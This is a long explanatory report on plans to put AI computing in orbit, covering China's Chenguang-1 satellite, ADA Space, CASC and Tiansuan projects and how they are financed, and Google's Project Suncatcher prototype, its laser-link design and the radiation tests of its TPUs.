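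Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms and carries a server with eight AI processor cards. Cheng Bin, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, told Beijing Daily that such a server is a basic building block of a data centre and can comfortably run common models for conversation and text. Data centres on the ground link thousands of cards. Zhang has called the satellite a small first step.

Beijing Youth Daily's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行* (2026) gives Chenguang-1's 25,000 TOPS as a rating for 4-bit whole numbers (INT4). Models can run on such coarse numbers, usually with some loss of accuracy, but training generally needs greater precision. ADA Space's Libra is rated for 8-bit numbers. If Chenguang-1's chips run half as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 4-bit ones, it has about 40 per cent of Libra's speed.

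The power and cooling systems are more important to the Beijing plan than the computing speed. The Beijing News (2026), in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展*, gives Zhang's description of three new components:

- Concentrator solar cells, which focus sunlight onto a smaller area of cell, generate up to 6 kilowatts.
- A 270-volt circuit distributes the power. Zhang says no other spacecraft in orbit has a main circuit with such a high voltage.
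- A flexible radiator made with graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well, sheds up to 500 watts per square metre.

The high voltage reduces the current needed for the same power. Six kilowatts takes 22 amperes at 270 volts, compared with 214 at the 28 volts common on small satellites. Because the heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, the same cable would waste over 90 times as much power at 28 volts. A large data centre could not work at the voltages that small satellites use, so it is useful to test high voltage early.

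The radiator figure is physically plausible. A perfect emitter gives off 500 watts per square metre from one side at about 33 degrees Celsius, a reasonable temperature for a panel that cools electronics. At that rate, Chenguang-1 would need 12 square metres of radiator to shed its full 6 kilowatts, and a gigawatt version would need about two square kilometres.

On 27 November 2026, four months after the launch, the institute announced that the satellite had completed its planned tests of power, computing and cooling. It had run four specialist and two general-purpose models, performed inference and training, and communicated with the ground. The institute then opened the satellite to universities, companies and other research groups as a test platform. People's Daily's *北京发布太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台* (2026) repeated these results on 5 December.

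One of the specialist models, from the company Zhongke Tianta, monitors the satellite itself. According to China Science Daily's *在轨验证“智驾”技术！* (2026), it is designed to look for faults in the satellite's operating data, predict which parts may fail, and continue training in orbit as more data comes in. This could reduce the work of ground controllers, who would struggle to check thousands of satellites by hand. The article appeared three days after the launch, so it does not report results.

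The published results show that the satellite works but include little about its performance. They omit the size of the models, the length of the training runs and the power the server used while training. Six kilowatts is a peak figure, and the reports do not include how long the satellite can sustain it. ADA Space has published more about Libra's training.

Chenguang-1 also carries a laser terminal from Laser Starcom, a Beijing company that has tested a link of 400 gigabits per second between two of its own satellites. The reported tests of Chenguang-1 do not include a laser link to another computing satellite, and the institute does not yet have a second computing satellite.

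For 2027, Zhang plans a second-generation test satellite and more work on power, cooling and assembly in orbit. He wants the project to move from testing the technology to small-scale demonstrations. This will probably leave the institute well short of 1,000 petaflops at the end of the first phase, because reaching that figure would take dozens of satellites like Chenguang-1, or a few that are much more powerful.

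Cai Yongxiang of Beijing's science and technology commission told reporters that Beijing organisations operate or helped develop 39 satellites in orbit that can run AI. Few of these are connected to the 16 centres. Cai also counted two test platforms with more than 100 users between them. Most of those users are probably on the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications platform, which already had more than 100 in August.

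### CASC's gigawatt proposal

CASC announced its proposal in early 2026 as one of its priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The others were space tourism, space traffic management and the use of resources in space. In China in Space's translation of the statement, CASC calls for "gigawatt-scale space-based digital and intelligent infrastructure" that combines cloud, edge and endpoint computing. On the ground, cloud computing takes place in large data centres, edge computing on smaller computers close to where data originates, and endpoint computing on devices such as phones and sensors. In orbit, the equivalents might be large computing stations, smaller computing satellites and imaging satellites, though CASC has not explained how it would divide the work.

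Under the proposal, satellites would process data from Earth, computers on the ground would process data from satellites, and the two would also work on tasks together. The statement doesn't specify how many satellites there would be, their orbit, the cost or the computing speed.

The timetable is also unclear. 环球网 reports that CASC will build the infrastructure during the five-year plan, which could mean finishing a gigawatt system by 2030 or only starting one. Finishing by 2030 would put CASC years ahead of the Beijing institute, which doesn't plan to begin large-scale assembly until 2031. Starting by 2030 seems much more realistic, since Zhao says the solar panels on today's commercial satellites typically measure 30 to 40 square metres and produce only kilowatts.

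CASC could draw on Chinese research into orbital solar power stations, which would collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth. This research began in 2008 and moved to testing in 2013. China in Space points out that an orbital data centre needs much of the same equipment for generating power and shedding heat, but uses the electricity on board. It therefore avoids the most difficult part of a solar power station, sending large amounts of energy through the atmosphere, and only has to send down the results of its computing.

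CASC has hardware for related purposes, including rockets and satellites, but no satellite in orbit is publicly known to belong to the gigawatt project.

### The two satellites launched on 29 November 2026

A launch in late November may have been connected with one of these plans. A Long March 6C rocket carried four satellites from Taiyuan in northern China. Xinhua's *China launches four new satellites into space* (2026) calls two of them "space-based cloud technology verification satellites", but does not name their operator or a wider programme, or describe their computers.

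The name alone is weak evidence, because cloud computing is part of both CASC's proposal and the platform run by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and other organisations also use the term. The rocket is not conclusive either, because CASC also launches satellites for other organisations. A connection with the Beijing institute seems unlikely, since the institute held its conference two days before the launch and described its next test satellite as work for 2027. Until an operator comes forward, these satellites should not be counted as hardware for any of the plans.

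### The Tiansuan company and the Tiansuan Constellation

At least two separate projects use the name Tiansuan, roughly "sky computing". Zhongke Tiansuan, also called Comospace, is a company founded in 2024. The Tiansuan Constellation is a research network linked with Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. They have different leaders and hardware, and their similar names are not evidence of a connection.

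The company's main achievement is building a computer that lasts in orbit. By December 2025, its Aurora 1000 had operated for more than 1,000 days aboard one of China's Jilin-1 imaging satellites, according to Xinhua. The computer must therefore have reached orbit by early 2023, before the company existed, so its developers presumably began the work elsewhere. The company uses industrial-grade chips, which are cheaper and faster than chips made for space but more vulnerable to radiation. A charged particle can flip a bit in memory or crash the processor, so the company adds spare components, corrects errors and restarts the system after a failure.

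The company planned to test Aurora 5000, a more powerful computer with a Chinese-made graphics processor, in orbit during 2026. It is unclear whether Aurora 5000 has flown. Jitian Star A-04, a satellite launched alongside Chenguang-1, also carries Chinese graphics processors, but Hu and Song do not link it to the company.

Zhongke Tiansuan ultimately wants to build a "space supercomputer" in low Earth orbit. Its chief executive, Liu Yaoqi, expects to start with satellite images, then support communications networks, and later serve users on Earth, such as driverless cars and ships. He has not said how large the supercomputer would be.

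The university's constellation began with the satellite Beiyou-1. Professor Wang Shangguang's team developed its computing platform with Spacety, according to Nanosats Database's *Beiyou-1 Spacecraft*. In June 2026 the network gained ground stations in Beijing and Hefei, adding to those in eastern and southern China, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026).

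The university has also published unusually detailed performance data for its satellites. In *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues report that heat and available energy limit how much of its computing capacity BUPT-1, the university's first satellite, can use at any given time. A satellite may have to pause a calculation to cool down or save its battery. In one test, overheating interrupted a model that answers questions about images, and the satellite had to recover the model's working memory to continue from where it had stopped.

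On a second satellite, BUPT-2, the researchers tested a system that updates software by sending only the parts that have changed. The satellite rebuilds the complete program on board and can return to the old version if something goes wrong. The system cut the time needed to send updates by an average of 57 per cent, and every update arrived correctly. Such methods would be useful on any computing satellite, but they do not solve the problem of powering and cooling a gigawatt of processors. Li and colleagues say nobody has yet proved that large orbital data centres, including those proposed by American companies, are practical.

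A third organisation with a similar name, Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan, plans an initial network of 150 satellites and eventually 1,000. It had launched none by 31 July 2026, according to NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026).

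## How far does the Chinese state pay for and direct these projects?

English-language reports often call China's orbital computing projects "state-backed", and public money does reach all three of the main ones, though from different parts of the state. Zhejiang Lab is a public research institute. ADA Space is a privately run company with mostly state-owned customers. Orbital Chenguang grew out of an institute that the Beijing city government supports, and its 57.7 billion yuan of bank credit is money it may be able to borrow rather than cash it already has. Most of the support comes from provinces and cities. No national target or budget for orbital computing has become public.

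### Zhejiang Lab and the owners of the first 12 satellites

Zhejiang Lab was founded in 2017 by the Zhejiang provincial government, the public Zhejiang University and one private company, Alibaba. The lab has not published its spending on its satellite network, but ADA Space's accounts give a partial figure. In 2025, the company earned 53.6 million yuan from a state research institution in Zhejiang that works on intelligent computing, a description that fits the lab. A research institution in the province, presumably the same one, had ordered two computing satellites, payload services for ten more, and a set of tracking and control equipment.

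A state-owned company in Sichuan, ADA Space's home province, took the other ten satellites through a finance lease. Leasing companies buy the satellites from ADA Space, rent them to the Sichuan company, and legally own them until it has made all its payments. ADA Space delivered exactly 12 satellites in 2025, so these two orders almost certainly account for the whole group launched that May. State bodies were therefore the customers for all 12, although a private company built them.

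### ADA Space's shareholders and customers

Lu Chuan, an engineer who worked at a university in Chengdu from 2006 to 2021, founded ADA Space in 2018. Before the company went public, he controlled 30.8 per cent of the votes, partly through agreements with other shareholders. Those agreements were due to end at the listing. After that and the sale of new shares, he would control about 22 per cent.

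ADA Space has had public investors from the start. ifeng's *国星宇航启动港股招股* (2026) reports that Shenzhen Capital Group, which the city of Shenzhen controls, joined the company's first investment round of 25 million yuan in 2018. Later shareholders include Jinko Power, a listed solar company, and several investment companies with names that refer to Chengdu, Neijiang, Guanghan and Taizhou. Some of these probably belong to local governments. Chinese cities often invest in a company hoping to get a factory, and ADA Space has a production centre in Taizhou and a subsidiary in Guanghan.

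The table shows ADA Space's results. The last column adds up those of its five largest customers that the company identifies as state-owned or state-run.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Revenue from state customers among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 507.5 | 139.3 | 20% |
| 2024 | 553.5 | 177.2 | 23% |
| 2025 | 702.7 | 255.9 | 52% |
| First half of 2026 | 226 | 151 | No breakdown |

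The true shares may be higher, because smaller customers may also be state-owned. Most of the revenue has little to do with computing in orbit. In 2025, 63 per cent came from products such as 3D city models and software for local governments, and 37 per cent from satellites and related services.

State customers have been slow to pay. ADA Space typically funds much of the work itself and collects the balance after the customer accepts the work, so it is in effect lending money to parts of the state. According to ifeng, the company took an average of 611 days to collect its receivables in the first half of 2026, and state-owned customers owed 73 per cent of the total.

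Some of the money also flows back to state-owned companies. In 2025, ADA Space bought 112 million yuan of launch services from a state-owned company based in Shanghai. It also paid a state-owned Sichuan company 44 million yuan for offices and an exhibition hall. The Sichuan company is apparently the one that leased the ten satellites. Sales to it brought in about 121 million yuan, but at a gross margin of only 4.7 per cent, so the order looks more like help from an early customer than a generous hidden subsidy.

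### The Hong Kong listing

ADA Space passed its listing hearing on 29 October 2026, after applying three times, according to STAR Market Daily's *百亿商业航天独角兽国星宇航通过港股聆讯* (2026). Trading began on 13 November. The company sold 30.12 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total, at HK$24.90 each, which AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026) reports was the bottom of the price range. The shares closed their first day at HK$24.02, down 3.5 per cent, according to 中国经济网's *国星宇航募7.5亿港元首日破发 锦信晶科能源浮亏3.5%* (2026).

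The sale raised HK$750 million. According to ADA Space's allotment announcement, HK$652 million (very roughly 570 million yuan) remained after HK$98 million in listing costs. The company plans to spend it on research, satellite production and a research centre in Shenzhen. It expects its computing satellites to sell for about 28 million yuan each, so the whole sum would pay for around 20 of them. At the same price, the 2,800 satellites in its Star Compute programme would cost about 78 billion yuan.

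ADA Space doesn't have to raise all of that itself, because it sells satellites and can still operate them as part of its network. In May 2026 it had orders for 37 satellites worth 1.23 billion yuan. By late October, STAR Market Daily put the orders at 114. It is unclear how many of the new orders came from state customers, but the programme's growth depends much more on buyers like these than on the stock market.

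The listing suggests that the company cannot count on unlimited state funding. It accepted the lowest price in its offer range and spent 13 per cent of the proceeds on the listing itself. It also stopped compiling detailed 3D maps, because Chinese law restricts foreign investment in that business. Investors still value the company highly. Finet reports that it was valued at 11.55 billion yuan after a private funding round in April. The November offer price valued it somewhat higher, at about HK$15 billion.

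### Orbital Chenguang and its credit lines

Orbital Chenguang has closer links to government. The company was set up around the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, whose consortium has 24 member organisations. The institute has the support of Beijing's science and technology commission and of the body that runs Zhongguancun Science Park, the city's main technology district. According to Tang, the two public bodies announced the plan for the orbital data centre themselves.

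China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* describes two kinds of financing that the company announced on 20 April 2026. In the first, eight investors bought shares for an undisclosed amount. Most appear to be private venture funds or companies, including Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital and Inno Angel Fund, but one is an investment arm of CSC Financial, a brokerage with large state shareholders.

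The second was a set of "strategic credit lines" from 12 banks, totalling 57.7 billion yuan, or about 8.4 billion dollars. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) describes the lenders as state-owned or state-linked, and nearly all of them are. Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications are among China's six big state-owned commercial banks. Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou have city governments among their shareholders. The main exception is China Minsheng Bank, which was founded by private companies.

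A credit line is a bank's undertaking to lend up to a limit. The borrower receives nothing when the bank grants the line. It has to ask for money when it needs it, pay interest on what it takes, and pay it back. How firmly the bank is bound depends on the contract:

- With a committed line, the bank must lend as long as the borrower meets agreed conditions. It usually charges a fee for keeping the money available.
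- With an uncommitted line, the bank reviews each request and can refuse. It gives up very little by announcing a large limit.

Orbital Chenguang has not published the terms of its credit lines. The word "strategic" suggests a general cooperation agreement in which the banks approve each loan separately, but this is an inference. Semafor's phrase "financing commitments" may therefore be too strong. TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) notes that the credit lines are not immediately usable capital. The company has not disclosed whether it has drawn on them.

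Orbital Chenguang would find it hard to borrow anything close to the limit at this stage. Interest at 3 per cent on 57.7 billion yuan would be 1.7 billion yuan a year, more than twice ADA Space's entire revenue in 2025. Banks also usually want security for large loans, and a satellite is poor security because nobody can repossess it. The leasing companies that bought ADA Space's ten satellites had a state-owned customer to make the payments, but Orbital Chenguang has not yet announced a large customer.

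The credit lines are also large for the industry, at 4.5 times all the disclosed investment in private Chinese space companies in the first half of 2026. That investment came to 12.79 billion yuan across 79 deals, according to China Securities Journal's *商业航天企业竞逐行业第一股* (2026). Unlike investors' money, though, loans have to be repaid.

The institute is known to have received much less than the credit lines offer. China in Space puts earlier backing from the Beijing government and the computer maker Lenovo at a combined 140 million yuan or more, but doesn't give each one's share. That is about 0.25 per cent of the credit lines, enough for test satellites like Chenguang-1 but not for a gigawatt data centre. The credit lines are better evidence of official approval than of funding, since a dozen banks would be unlikely to publicly back a project that Beijing's leaders disliked.

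### Beijing's innovation centre

In June 2026, Beijing approved a Space Computing Industry Innovation Centre. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications leads it together with companies in the field. Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) lists six research areas:

- reliable, heat-resistant chips designed for space
- on-board computers with very fast connections between them
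- satellite platforms and common standards
- large AI models that can run on limited power
- a network that joins space and ground systems for tracking and controlling satellites
- ways to sell orbital computing as a service, including "tokenized operations", which probably means charging for each token a model processes.

Work on these topics would help almost any computing satellite, from a small imaging spacecraft to a module of one of the planned data centres. The centre is also meant to connect the parts of the industry and support the satellite Internet of Things, in which satellites link sensors and other devices on the ground. Wang Shangguang, the dean of the university's computer science school, argues that Beijing is well placed because it already has companies that make rockets, satellites, AI models and chips. This is a common form of local industrial policy, in which a city picks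 a promising field and encourages its own companies to work together. The announcement gives no budget, so it is unclear how much the city is contributing.

Zhongke Tiansuan, another Beijing company and the developer of the Aurora computers, has raised hundreds of millions of yuan in an early funding round without support from a comparable city plan. It aims to put 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs in orbit by 2030, according to Caixin Global (2026).

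### National plans and control

China's five-year plans set priorities, which ministries, provinces and state-owned companies turn into their own programmes. CASC itself set the gigawatt goal often associated with the 15th Five-Year Plan. According to China in Space, it is unclear whether CASC would build the computing satellites itself or coordinate commercial companies. The national space agency's action plan for commercial space from 2025 to 2027 covers the industry as a whole. In June 2025, the industry ministry selected ADA Space's "zero-carbon space computing centre" for a programme to strengthen computing infrastructure, but no grant is publicly known.

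The central government's clearest power over these projects is to refuse them permission. Every Chinese civil satellite needs approval before launch from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency. The commission considers whether the project is technically feasible, whether the applicant has the resources, and how many of its previously approved satellites it has launched. Of the 60 satellites approved for ADA Space in February 2025, 12 had been launched and two lost by May 2026, leaving 46. If the eight launched in October came out of the same allowance, 38 remain. The government also files companies' claims to frequencies and orbits with the International Telecommunication Union, because companies cannot file their own.

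American companies also need licences, and SpaceX had to apply for its million satellites, so needing permission does not make a project a government programme. The projects differ more in who pays for them. Google funds Suncatcher itself and has not published a budget. Orbital Chenguang's credit lines total about nine months of the rent that Google has agreed to pay SpaceX for computers on the ground. Google can therefore afford years of experiments without a bank loan or a city's support, but it can also cancel the project if its managers lose interest.

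The Chinese projects don't look like parts of one central programme. Zhejiang Lab, ADA Space and the Beijing institute have separate targets, designs and timetables, and two of them count the same 12 satellites as their own. A central planner would probably have divided the work more clearly. The lab is a provincial research project, and the institute's data centre is mainly a product of the city of Beijing's industrial policy. ADA Space is best described as a private venture that relies heavily on public customers.

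The central government could step in later to shape orbital computing, as it did in industries such as solar panels and electric cars after Chinese cities and provinces had backed competing companies for years. A large programme run by CASC would be one sign of this shift. The NDRC's next decisions on ADA Space would be another, because the company expects to ask for approval of 100 more satellites by 2028 and cannot get far towards 2,800 without it.

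## What is Project Suncatcher designed to do, and what has it flown?

Project Suncatcher is Google's plan for a group of small satellites that work together as a single data centre. They would fly so close together that lasers could carry data between them fast enough to train large AI models. The prototype that Google launched on 1 October 2026 has answered simple prompts, but it has no second satellite to exchange data with. Google plans to test the laser links with two more satellites in 2027.

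### A data centre made of separate satellites

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and seven colleagues, all at Google, 2025) describes the plan that Google published in November 2025. The researchers expect AI's demand for electricity to keep growing, and their intermediate goal is a system in space that performs about as well as a data centre on the ground. The satellites would fly in a band of dawn-dusk orbits, which the researchers estimate has room for terawatts of computing, thousands of times the gigawatt that the Beijing institute plans for each of its centres.

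The Beijing institute wants to dock modules together into very large structures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue against this. People or robots would have to assemble the structure in orbit, and it would have more difficulty avoiding debris and need extra mass to hold it together. Separate satellites fit inside ordinary rockets, and Google could add them gradually, but they need extremely fast laser links.

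The paper does not specify the size of each satellite or the number of TPUs it would carry, and its cluster of 81 satellites is only an illustration. A pilot project could send its results to the ground by radio, but a full system would need lasers for that too, and the atmosphere distorts their beams. The best demonstration of a laser link to the ground that the paper cites, by a NASA mission in 2023, reached 200 gigabits per second, about a fiftieth of the paper's target for links between satellites. Such a cluster would therefore suit work that needs a lot of computation but little data from the ground.

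Repairs are another open problem. Technicians replace failed TPUs on Earth, but the easiest solution in orbit is to launch spare chips, which adds weight.

### Why the laser links have to be short

In Google's data centres, optical connections carry hundreds of gigabits per second for each TPU during training. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, too little for one TPU. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second on each link.

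They would use dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which is already common in data centres. It sends many slightly different wavelengths of infrared light down the same path, each with its own stream of data. With 24 wavelengths at 400 gigabits per second each, one beam carries 9.6 terabits per second. The equipment is available off the shelf, but it needs about 240 microwatts of light at the receiver, while ordinary long-range satellite links work with around one microwatt.

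A laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 kilometres, a 5-watt beam from a telescope 10 centimetres wide has a radius of at least 95 metres, and a receiving telescope of the same width collects at most 1.6 microwatts. At these distances, halving the gap between the satellites quadruples the received power. To receive 150 times as much, they would have to be about 12 times closer, or roughly 400 kilometres apart. In the paper, the limit for 24 wavelengths is about 300 kilometres.

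The satellites have to fly within a kilometre of each other so that several beams can run side by side without merging, although power alone would allow them to be farther apart. A beam of radius *a* and wavelength *λ* stays narrow over a distance of about *πa²/λ*. For a radius of 5 centimetres and the infrared light Google would use, that distance is 5 kilometres. Halving the radius cuts the distance to a quarter, but four of the smaller beams fit into the same area. The table shows the results, assuming that every beam carries the full 9.6 terabits per second.

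| Distance between satellites | Beams within a 10-centimetre opening | Total data rate (terabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 300 km | 1 | 9.6 |
| 1.25 km | 4 | 38 |
| 0.32 km | 16 | 154 |

Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, says the satellites need links of "tens of terabits per second" to perform comparably to a data centre on the ground. By the figures in the table, that requires at least four beams and satellites little more than a kilometre apart. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, also writes that the receivers need thousands of times more light than conventional links provide, but by the paper's own figures they need hundreds of times more.

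Each satellite must also keep its laser beam within about 5 millimetres of a target 5 kilometres away. This is demanding, but commercial laser terminals already point this precisely over much longer distances.

Most other companies planning orbital data centres would run each satellite largely on its own. SpaceX also intends to use laser links, but its satellites would be too far apart to share one calculation, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). Google's design is harder to build, but if it works, it could train models too large for any single satellite.

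### How 81 satellites would stay together

The 81 satellites in the example form a flat cluster with a radius of one kilometre, at an average altitude of 650 kilometres. The distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres. The cluster lies in the plane of its orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit that plane roughly faces the Sun, so the satellites can spread out without shading each other.

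The satellites can't simply hold fixed positions in the cluster, because a higher satellite takes longer to circle the Earth. One that stayed 500 metres above the cluster's centre would fall almost five kilometres behind it in one orbit. Correcting this with thrusters would quickly use up its fuel.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues avoid the problem by giving all 81 satellites the same orbital period. Each follows a slightly different ellipse, so it spends half of every orbit above the cluster's centre and half below it. It falls behind while it is high and catches up while it is low. Seen from the centre, it traces a loop twice as long in the direction of flight as it is tall. A satellite at the edge of the cluster moves up to a kilometre ahead and behind, and up to 500 metres above and below. If the Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed the satellites, they would all return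 to their starting positions after each orbit without using any fuel. They would also keep the same neighbours, so they would not have to keep aiming their lasers at new ones.

The Earth's bulge at the equator slightly distorts this pattern because it pulls a little differently on each satellite. Google's researchers found that changing the proportions of the loop from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 could offset most of this effect. For a satellite one kilometre from the centre, the remaining drift is less than 3 metres per second over a year, compared with an orbital speed of about 7,500 metres per second. Air resistance matters mainly when it differs between satellites, because equal drag leaves the formation intact.

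Software would plan the remaining corrections. Google suggests simulating how the whole cluster moves, measuring how far it departs from the desired shape, and then working backwards to find which thruster firings would reduce the error. Developers train neural networks in much the same way, so Google could use its existing machine-learning tools.

All the evidence for this part of the design comes from calculations and simulations, and no existing constellation flies this close together. The fuel estimate looks encouraging, but it does not cover problems such as a failed thruster, which would leave a satellite drifting among neighbours only 100 to 200 metres away. The paper mentions adding a sideways motion to the satellites' paths as a possible safety measure, but does not work out how the cluster would respond to a failure.

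### Ground tests of the lasers

Google has tested the optical equipment on a laboratory bench, using off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second in each direction between two transceivers across a short stretch of open air. The often-quoted figure of 1.6 terabits per second is the total for both directions.

The test shows that this kind of data-centre equipment can work without a fibre between the two ends. In each direction, it reached the equivalent of two of the 24 channels planned for one beam. Both ends were stationary, so the test could not show whether two satellites can hold the link while they move, vibrate and change temperature. Google will have to test that with the satellites planned for 2027.

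### Ground tests of the chips

Google also tested Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, for radiation damage at a University of California, Davis laboratory. A cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, fired protons at the chip and its host server while they ran. The researchers kept the heat sinks attached so that the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below to avoid the largest one. Some tests focused on the memory or the processor, and others ran a complete AI model.

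Radiation damages chips in two ways. Over the years, charge builds up in the insulating layers and slowly degrades the chip. This damage depends on the total dose, measured in rads. A single particle can also cause errors immediately, even in a new chip.

The total-dose results were good. The table compares them with the paper's estimate of the dose in orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium.

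| Dose (rads) | Meaning | Time in orbit at the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Expected dose in one year | 1 year |
| 750 | Expected dose over the planned lifetime | 5 years |
| 2,000 | Irregularities began in tests of the high-bandwidth memory | 13 years |
| 15,000 | Highest dose tested, on one chip, with no permanent failure from accumulated dose | 100 years |

The memory therefore tolerated almost three times the five-year dose before it showed any problems, and the rest of the chip kept working at up to 20 times that dose. With that margin, the chips could probably survive five years without special hardening, although they do need the shielding. But only one chip was tested at the highest dose, and the tests were fast. At full intensity, the beam could deliver five years' worth of radiation in 45 seconds. Chips in orbit receive it slowly while also going through years of heating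 and cooling.

Errors caused by single particles are a bigger concern. While running an AI model, the chip produced a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rads. At the expected dose rate, each chip would have about nine a year. Google's researchers calculate that if a chip produced one answer a second, this would affect roughly one in three million answers, which many uses could tolerate.

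Training is more vulnerable because the chips keep combining their results, so an error in one can spread through the whole model. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that each satellite in Google's eventual clusters would carry dozens of TPUs. If each carried 24, a cluster of 81 satellites would have 1,944 chips and suffer a silent error about every half hour. Software can catch some of these errors by repeating calculations or checking for implausible results, but this takes extra time and computation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

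The chip also had memory errors that its correction system detected but could not repair. They occurred about once every 44 rads, which would be three to four times a year in orbit. These errors stopped the program, which makes them easier to deal with than silent ones. The host server's processor and memory would each cause a crash or restart about once every three years.

Satellites also encounter cosmic rays, which include atomic nuclei much heavier than protons. These nuclei are rarer, but a single one can deposit far more energy in a chip. The proton tests could not fully reproduce their effects, which is one reason to fly the hardware.

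### The prototype in orbit

Planet Labs operates the prototype for Google. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator, and its solar panels generate up to one kilowatt. Before the launch, both companies described the project as a test of whether TPUs can work in space. Beals called this first flight "a very minimal test", and Google hopes it will last a year.

A launch subjects a satellite to strong vibration and acceleration of up to 10 times the force of gravity. Individual parts such as the TPUs can experience forces of 50 to 100 times gravity. Rojas reports that engineers prepared by shaking the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch. They also put it in a vacuum chamber that reproduces the temperatures of space.

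The satellite launched with more than 100 other spacecraft on SpaceX's Transporter-18 rideshare flight. Engineers then spent about three weeks checking its systems. During these checks, they switched on the host computer and the TPUs and ran the first machine-learning tests. The chips started up after the launch, which is a useful result because the proton tests had not covered vibration.

### Why the chips run only in short bursts

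Reports differ on how long the TPUs can run and why they have to stop. On the day of the launch, NPR reported that heat would limit them to 15 minutes at a time. ADA Space used the same figure in its comparison with Libra.

Reports after the first test give a time limit of about 20 minutes. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites TechCrunch's explanation that the satellite has too little power to run more than one of its four TPUs at once. IT Home attributes the time limit to heat and power, while 新智元 mentions only heat.

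The best available figure for the number of chips is one TPU at a time. NPR gave no number, so its report does not contradict the later ones. The 15- and 20-minute figures may differ because one was the plan before launch and the other is what the engineers found in orbit.

Google's statements are consistent with both explanations for the time limit. Before the launch, the company called cooling the chips "a crucial research challenge", and Beals told NPR that the radiators were among the heaviest parts of the satellite. Omar Sanseviero, who works on the Gemma models at Google DeepMind, wrote that the model had run on stored solar energy, which suggests that a battery supplied at least some of the power.

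Battery charge and heat could both limit how long each run lasts. If the satellite used a full kilowatt for 15 minutes, it would need a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, about as much as four or five laptop batteries hold. If none of that energy escaped as heat, it would warm 50 kilograms of aluminium by about 20 degrees Celsius. After each run, the satellite would have to recharge its battery and let its parts cool. Limited power probably explains why only one chip can run at a time, but it is still unclear whether a low battery or rising temperature ends each run.

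Both limits are weak evidence about the TPUs themselves, because a larger satellite could carry more solar panels and radiators, though it would weigh more. The TPUs have run only briefly, so the prototype has not yet shown that a TPU can work continuously in orbit, as it would have to in a data centre.

### The first answer from orbit

Google announced the prototype satellite's first answer on 30 October 2026. Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls it the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit and says it came that week, so the satellite may have produced it a few days earlier.

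Engineers had loaded Gemma 4, one of Google's open-weight models, onto the satellite before launch. They asked the model for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU circling the Earth. The satellite transmitted the answer, which began "Blue marble below", as it passed over Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Svalbard is a good place to communicate with satellites in near-polar orbits because they pass close to it on almost every circuit.

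The team then asked for limericks and status reports on the satellite's systems. The haiku was useful mainly as a test, because the radio, power supply, host computer, TPU and model all had to work together to produce it. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the satellite was working normally. The announcement came before the main heat and radiation tests, so the published results show that the chip works in orbit but not how often it makes errors there.

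Google's claim to be first applies only to its own kind of chip. The American company Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, in November 2025 and ran an earlier Gemma model on it the following month, according to OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’*. Starcloud also used the chip to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, according to 新智元. ADA Space had run Alibaba's Qwen3 in orbit by then.

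### What one satellite cannot test

Google can use the prototype to learn whether the TPUs survive launch, how hot they get, and how well the satellite recovers from crashes. It will learn less about long-term radiation damage. If the prototype's orbit and shielding are similar to those in the paper, each chip will receive about 150 rads in the planned year, which is a fifth of the dose expected over a full working life and less than a tenth of the dose at which the memory tests became irregular.

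It may not produce many silent errors either. If the satellite completed a 20-minute run on every orbit of a little over an hour and a half, one TPU would be running about a fifth of the time. At the rate from the proton tests, Google should then expect only about two silent errors in the year. Finding none would be reassuring but could easily be luck, while ten would be a clear sign that the ground tests had underestimated the error rate.

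More importantly, a single satellite can't test Suncatcher's central idea, because it can't fly in formation, send data to a neighbour or share a calculation with chips on another spacecraft. Starcloud's satellite and Libra can each train models on their own, so a successful year for the prototype would mainly show that Google's chips can do similar work.

Google originally planned to test the chips and the links together. In November 2025 it announced a "learning mission" with two prototype satellites, which it hoped to launch by early 2027. Planet said the pair would fly in tandem with a fast link between them, and Beals wrote that they would test laser links for machine-learning tasks spread across both.

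Google has since split this into two steps. It launched one satellite several months before the original deadline, and plans to launch two linked satellites during 2027 if the first one's chips perform well. The new pair will also generate more power. This plan calls for three prototypes instead of two. The test of the links may come later than Google first intended, though a launch early in 2027 would mean little or no delay.

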